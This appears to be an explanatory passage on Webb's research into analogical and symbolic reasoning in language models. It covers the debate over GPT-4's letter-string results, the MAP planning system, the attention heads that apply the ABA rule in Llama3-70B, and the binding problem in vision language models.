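These results partly support the 2023 study. GPT-4 beat people on the original matrices and did almost as well with unfamiliar symbols, so it wasn't just recalling facts about numbers. But its accuracy fell by 33 points when the empty cell was moved, a change that leaves the rules the same and should hardly affect a solver who understood them. The effect of order on the stories is less certain because there were only 18 of them.

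### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to the letter-string results in a preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, and published a revised version under the same title in *PNAS Nexus* (2025). They argued that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task, because the solver has to work out the positions of two letters in the new order before seeing the relation between them. This requires accurate counting, which language models were known to be bad at.

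To separate the two tasks, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the question is what k w b f becomes. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, found that the last letter had moved two places along, and applied the same change to f. It correctly answered k w b t.

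For comparison, 99 people tried problems with steps of one letter, and 97 others tried problems with steps of two. GPT-4 without code solved only 21.7% of the problems. With code, its accuracy was not significantly different from people's (p = .92). In the preprint by Webb and colleagues, it made 50 errors on 120 problems (58% correct). Reasoning in words before answering helped GPT-4 a little, but much less than code did.

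Webb and colleagues then checked other explanations. When they told the code-running version not to use code, its accuracy was 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's. When they asked ordinary GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time. In the preprint, they also tried a new alphabet in case GPT-4 had learned from Hodel and West's published problems. GPT-4's scores hardly changed.

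Lewis and Mitchell rejected the argument about counting. They wrote that to see that f comes after b, a person only needs to know what "next" means in the alphabet provided, not that b is its sixth letter. Turning letters into numbers also defeats the purpose of letter strings, which Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter had designed to test general analogy-making without arithmetic. In the 2025 version, Webb and colleagues replied that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 had converted the letters to numbers on its own.

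The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule once it had the positions, which would be hard to explain if it were merely repeating its training data. Counting is a weaker explanation for problems with steps of one letter, since GPT-4 could already name the next letter. It doesn't obviously explain the matrices with a moved cell either, and the 2025 reply deals only with letter strings. Webb and colleagues attributed the trouble with gumballs to physical reasoning and the trouble with alphabets to counting. Each explanation is plausible, but if researchers attribute every failure to some other skill, no result could count as evidence that a model can't reason by analogy. The experiment with code avoids this problem for counting, because it supplied the missing skill and GPT-4's scores could still have stayed low.

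### Later evidence

Other researchers have since tested models on new kinds of analogy. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) paired words with symbols. One problem shows four asterisks beside "horse", six exclamation marks beside "ant" and two exclamation marks beside "chicken", and asks what belongs beside "human". The answer is two asterisks, because the type of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number of symbols matches its number of legs. On problems like this, the best model did at least as well as people in every condition and better in the hardest ones. But in a related set of problems, changing the order of the examples or adding an irrelevant one hurt the models' performance more than people's. Musker and colleagues concluded that LLMs show one way analogical reasoning could work, but probably not the way it works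 in people.

The disagreement continued into 2026. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) calls the evidence conflicting on whether models can carry analogies into new domains, and notes that adults do this easily and even children can when the domains are similar enough. The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) repeats Lewis and Mitchell's finding that people do significantly better than models on altered letter strings.

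That finding concerns GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. GPT-3 was no longer available by the time Lewis and Mitchell ran some of their tests, and they left out models trained specifically to reason. Their results are therefore little evidence of what current systems can do. But they show that a high score on one version of a problem may not carry over to another, which is a reason to test newer models on altered problems too.

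Even a model that passed every variation might not be reasoning as people do. Webb had raised this problem in Ober's 2023 press release, because OpenAI kept the workings of GPT-3 private and the group could study only its answers. "We're just doing inputs and getting outputs," Webb said, adding that this was less decisive than the group would have liked.

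## What has Webb studied at Microsoft Research and in Montreal?

By February 2025, Webb had moved from UCLA to Microsoft Research in New York. Papers from February and June 2025 give that affiliation but no job title. Webb had started working with Ida Momennejad, a principal researcher at Microsoft, in 2023, while still at UCLA. Momennejad was trying to make language models better at planning. Shanka Mondal, the Princeton engineer behind OCRA, joined them as a Microsoft intern.

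### Planning with several copies of a model

Language models of the time often failed at problems that take several steps. For example, when asked for a route through a building described in text, they moved between rooms that weren't connected. But when asked about the same move separately, they could tell that it was impossible. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, concluded that the models had the necessary skills but could not coordinate them.

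Their system, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), assigns each skill to a separate copy of an LLM, with its own instructions and up to three worked examples. The skills match functions that neuroscientists associate with particular brain regions. MAP works through a problem as follows:

1. One copy sets an intermediate goal.
2. A second proposes moves, and a third checks them against the rules. If a move is illegal, the third copy explains why and the second tries again.
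3. A fourth predicts the result of each legal move, and a fifth estimates how many steps would then remain. By repeating this, MAP can look a few moves ahead before it chooses.
4. A sixth checks whether MAP has reached the goal. If not, the search continues.

The researchers tested MAP on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They reworded it as a text problem with the same structure but no mention of disks or pegs, so that GPT-4 could not easily draw on descriptions of the puzzle in its training data. Easterbrook and Momennejad report in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* that GPT-4 alone solved 11% of three-disk problems and MAP solved 74%. MAP made no illegal moves, while other methods had illegal-move rates as high as 31%. MAP also solved some four-disk problems, although its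 examples had only three disks, while the other methods solved almost none.

Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with two other methods that, like MAP, call the model many times for each problem: a debate among identical copies of GPT-4 and a simpler search method. MAP beat both, so extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain its results. It also beat GPT-4 when they gave GPT-4 the same strategy for breaking up the puzzle. Specialized roles therefore seem to help, but it is less clear whether they need to resemble the brain's, since roles chosen without any neuroscience might have worked as well.

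These results come from GPT-4 and Llama3-70B, a smaller model that Meta released in 2024. Newer models handle much longer tasks, so the numbers measure how much an imposed structure helped the models of that period.

### Montreal and a return to Princeton

In late 2024, Webb announced plans to recruit master's and doctoral students for a lab at the Université de Montréal. Mila's profile of Webb lists one master's student there and two collaborating researchers at the University of Amsterdam, but doesn't name them.

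In January 2026, Webb and Dhanya Sridhar, a computer scientist at the same university, organized a four-day workshop on the cognitive basis of reasoning. It opened *Computational Ingredients of Reasoning*, a three-month program run by IVADO, an AI research consortium based at the university. Chua (2026) describes the talks in *Rethinking AI Reasoning through the Lens of Human Cognition*. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University argued that even the most advanced LLMs struggled to plan on their own, especially over many steps. Kambhampati also questioned whether the reasoning that models write out reflects real planning or merely improves their accuracy. Webb spoke next about what happens inside the models.

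By November 2026, Webb was back at Princeton. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) lists Webb's affiliation as the Princeton Neuroscience Institute and the psychology department, and doesn't mention Montreal. A July job notice, *Research Specialist II* (Princeton University, 2026), advertises a position in a "Webb Lab" at the institute, studying the mechanisms that LLMs use to reason. Neither document gives Webb's job title.

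### How a language model applies the ABA rule

Unlike GPT-3, Meta's Llama3-70B is openly available, so researchers could examine and alter its internal activity. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used it to study how a model follows the ABA rule, Webb's earlier test for neural networks. Jonathan Cohen was a co-author.

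Each problem has two complete examples and an unfinished third. With made-up words, it might be:

dax wug dax, blick fep blick, tov gim …

The answer is "tov". If the examples had followed the ABB rule, as in "dax wug wug", the answer would be "gim". The researchers used random English tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model got 95% of 2,000 problems right.

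An LLM processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has many attention heads, components that select which earlier pieces of text to draw information from. (They are unrelated to attention in the psychological sense.) Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of head work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "dax", they find the match and pass on its position instead of the word. A match in first place marks the word as an A, and a match in second place would mark it as a B.
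2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the text. They look back at the last word of each complete example, find an A both times, and predict another A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and retrieve "tov".

In the first step, Llama3-70B does something that Webb and colleagues had built into the Abstractor in 2023, but it learned to do this from text.

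### Testing the three steps

To test this account, Yang and colleagues transferred activity from one problem to another. Suppose the second problem is:

wug dax dax, fep blick blick, gim tov …

This problem follows ABB, so the answer is again "tov". The complete examples end in the same words as before, "dax" and "blick", but those words are now Bs instead of As. The researchers ran the model on both problems, then replaced some of its activity on the first with its activity on the second. If that activity represents the role B, the model should now treat "tov gim" as an ABB problem and answer "gim". The transferred activity can't simply have carried over that answer, since "gim" is not the answer to either problem.

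They measured the effect using the scores that a model gives to possible next words:

s = (score of "gim" − score of "tov", after the change) − (score of "gim" − score of "tov", before the change)

Suppose "tov" scores 8 and "gim" 3 before the change, and "tov" scores 4 and "gim" 9 afterward. The effect is (9 − 4) − (3 − 8) = 10. A head unrelated to the rule would have an effect near 0. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the two words in the unfinished example.

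The effects appeared in the predicted order, from early to late layers, and at the predicted places in the text. Relatively few heads were responsible. When the researchers disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same result with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them. They ran each of these two tests on 20 problems.

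They also checked whether they had rediscovered known components. Ordinary induction heads, which researchers had described in 2022, find an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it. A head's score as an ordinary induction head barely correlated with its score as a symbolic one (r = 0.13). The symbolic score correlated much more strongly (r = 0.82) with the head's score as another known type, which represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The symbolic induction heads are therefore largely a known group that Yang and colleagues explained in a new way.

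In further tests on 13 models from four families, the researchers found similar mechanisms in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but not in GPT-2. The GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did badly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

Yang and colleagues call the heads both necessary and sufficient for the task. By "sufficient" they mean that altering the heads changes the answer in the predicted way, which is weaker than showing that the heads could do the task alone. The heads' output kept some information about the particular words, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why content affects how well language models reason, as it does in people.

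The task's simplicity is a larger limitation. The task has two rules, both about sameness, and the model only has to decide whether to repeat the first word or the second. Full symbol processing also includes combining variables into larger structures, which this task does not require. According to Chua, the linguist Najoung Kim argued at the Montreal workshop that robust generalization depends on that kind of combination and that current LLMs still struggle with it. There is strong evidence that these models use something like variables on a simple problem, but much weaker evidence that this explains their reasoning in general.

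### Does the ability depend on the design or the data?

Yang and colleagues suspected that two features of the Transformer might help it learn symbols. The Transformer compares items using dot products, as the ESBN does, and it separates the information used to find an item from the information it retrieves. Li and Webb tested this by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. Most of these networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

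They measured how much each network relied on abstract roles. They averaged the network's activity at the last word of many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB examples. Then, on a new ABA problem, they subtracted the first average from the network's activity and added the second. If the network represents roles separately from words, its answer should switch to the one that ABB would give. The table shows how often the answer switched.

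| What varied | Least varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Number of different words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, using 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The second row is especially informative because all the networks in it were almost perfectly accurate on new problems like the ones in training. When every word always had the same role in training, a network could succeed by learning which words were As and which were Bs. Networks trained this way on only 100 words failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

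The network's design mattered much less. Answers still switched 100% of the time when Li and Webb removed the separation between finding and retrieving, and about 90% of the time when they replaced the dot products. Even a multilayer perceptron, a basic network with no attention heads, showed the same signs of abstract roles.

These findings also help explain why GPT-2, the exception in the earlier study, lacked symbol abstraction heads. A network built like GPT-2 can develop them if it trains on suitable problems, so the cause was probably GPT-2's training.

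The small networks also had symbol abstraction heads, but they then used a different method from Llama3-70B to produce the answer. They kept the two candidate words in separate parts of their internal activity, and the rule determined which word moved into the part that controls the output. The three steps in Llama3-70B are therefore only one way to solve the problem.

The results weaken Webb's 2020 case that a network needs built-in machinery for symbols. The relational bottleneck still has an advantage in learning from little data. The ESBN could learn a relation from four problems, while Li and Webb's networks failed to generalize after 200.

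### Why vision language models mix up objects

Vision language models (VLMs) have to solve a related problem. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a viewer has to connect each color with the right shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A 2024 paper Webb co-authored, *Understanding the limits of vision language models through the lens of the binding problem*, linked it to the trouble VLMs of the time had counting objects or finding one in a cluttered scene, even though they could explain complicated charts. On Bluesky, Webb wrote that the binding problem could explain many of their failures.

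Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the cause inside the models. They found that VLMs keep track of objects using location-based labels. An object on the left, for example, would get the same label whether it was a red square or a blue circle. The ESBN's labels were similarly independent of what they stood for. When VLMs confused the features of different objects, the researchers traced the errors to failures in this labeling.

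Another paper on Mila's list of Webb's publications, *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, proposes that VLMs are bad at examining a picture step by step. Nicholas Budny, Webb and colleagues compared people with VLMs on geometry, counting and mentally rotating objects. The longer people took on a task, the less accurate the models were. Such a weakness could be closely related to the binding problem, because people can avoid mixing up objects by attending to them one at a time.

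### Are minds symbolic after all?

Yang and colleagues concluded that networks do not need innate machinery for symbols, since Llama3-70B learned its own. They also concluded that one side of the old dispute over symbols may have been right that reasoning requires them in some form, since the model learned to use them.

Webb wrote *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) with Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake, Tom McCoy and Ellie Pavlick. Some of the best evidence that human minds are symbolic comes from how people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. In the paper's abstract, which Mila reproduces, Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern neural networks have similar abilities, so these abilities do not show that human thought is symbolic. They still see a role for symbols in describing the problems that minds have to solve, partly because networks usually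 learn from data that symbolic systems produced.

The two papers are hard to reconcile. If networks have these abilities only because they develop symbols internally, then the same abilities in people would still be evidence of symbols. The argument in *Whither symbols* works better if what the networks learn is too approximate to count as symbolic, and the imperfect variables in Llama3-70B are consistent with that view. Webb had also objected on Bluesky to crediting a network's success to symbolic methods. When a new model matched average human performance on ARC, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules, Webb called it "ridiculous" to pretend that the model was really doing program synthesis, searching for a program that solves the puzzle.

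To settle the question, researchers would need to know what steps a network carries out. Webb, Momennejad and others called for research into those steps in a second position paper, *We Need an Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (2025).

Webb may also extend the approach to music, the subject of one of Webb's undergraduate degrees. In February 2026, Webb spoke about symbol processing at BRAMS, a Montreal laboratory that studies music and the brain. According to the abstract, the talk would cover how similar studies could be used to investigate how people understand music.
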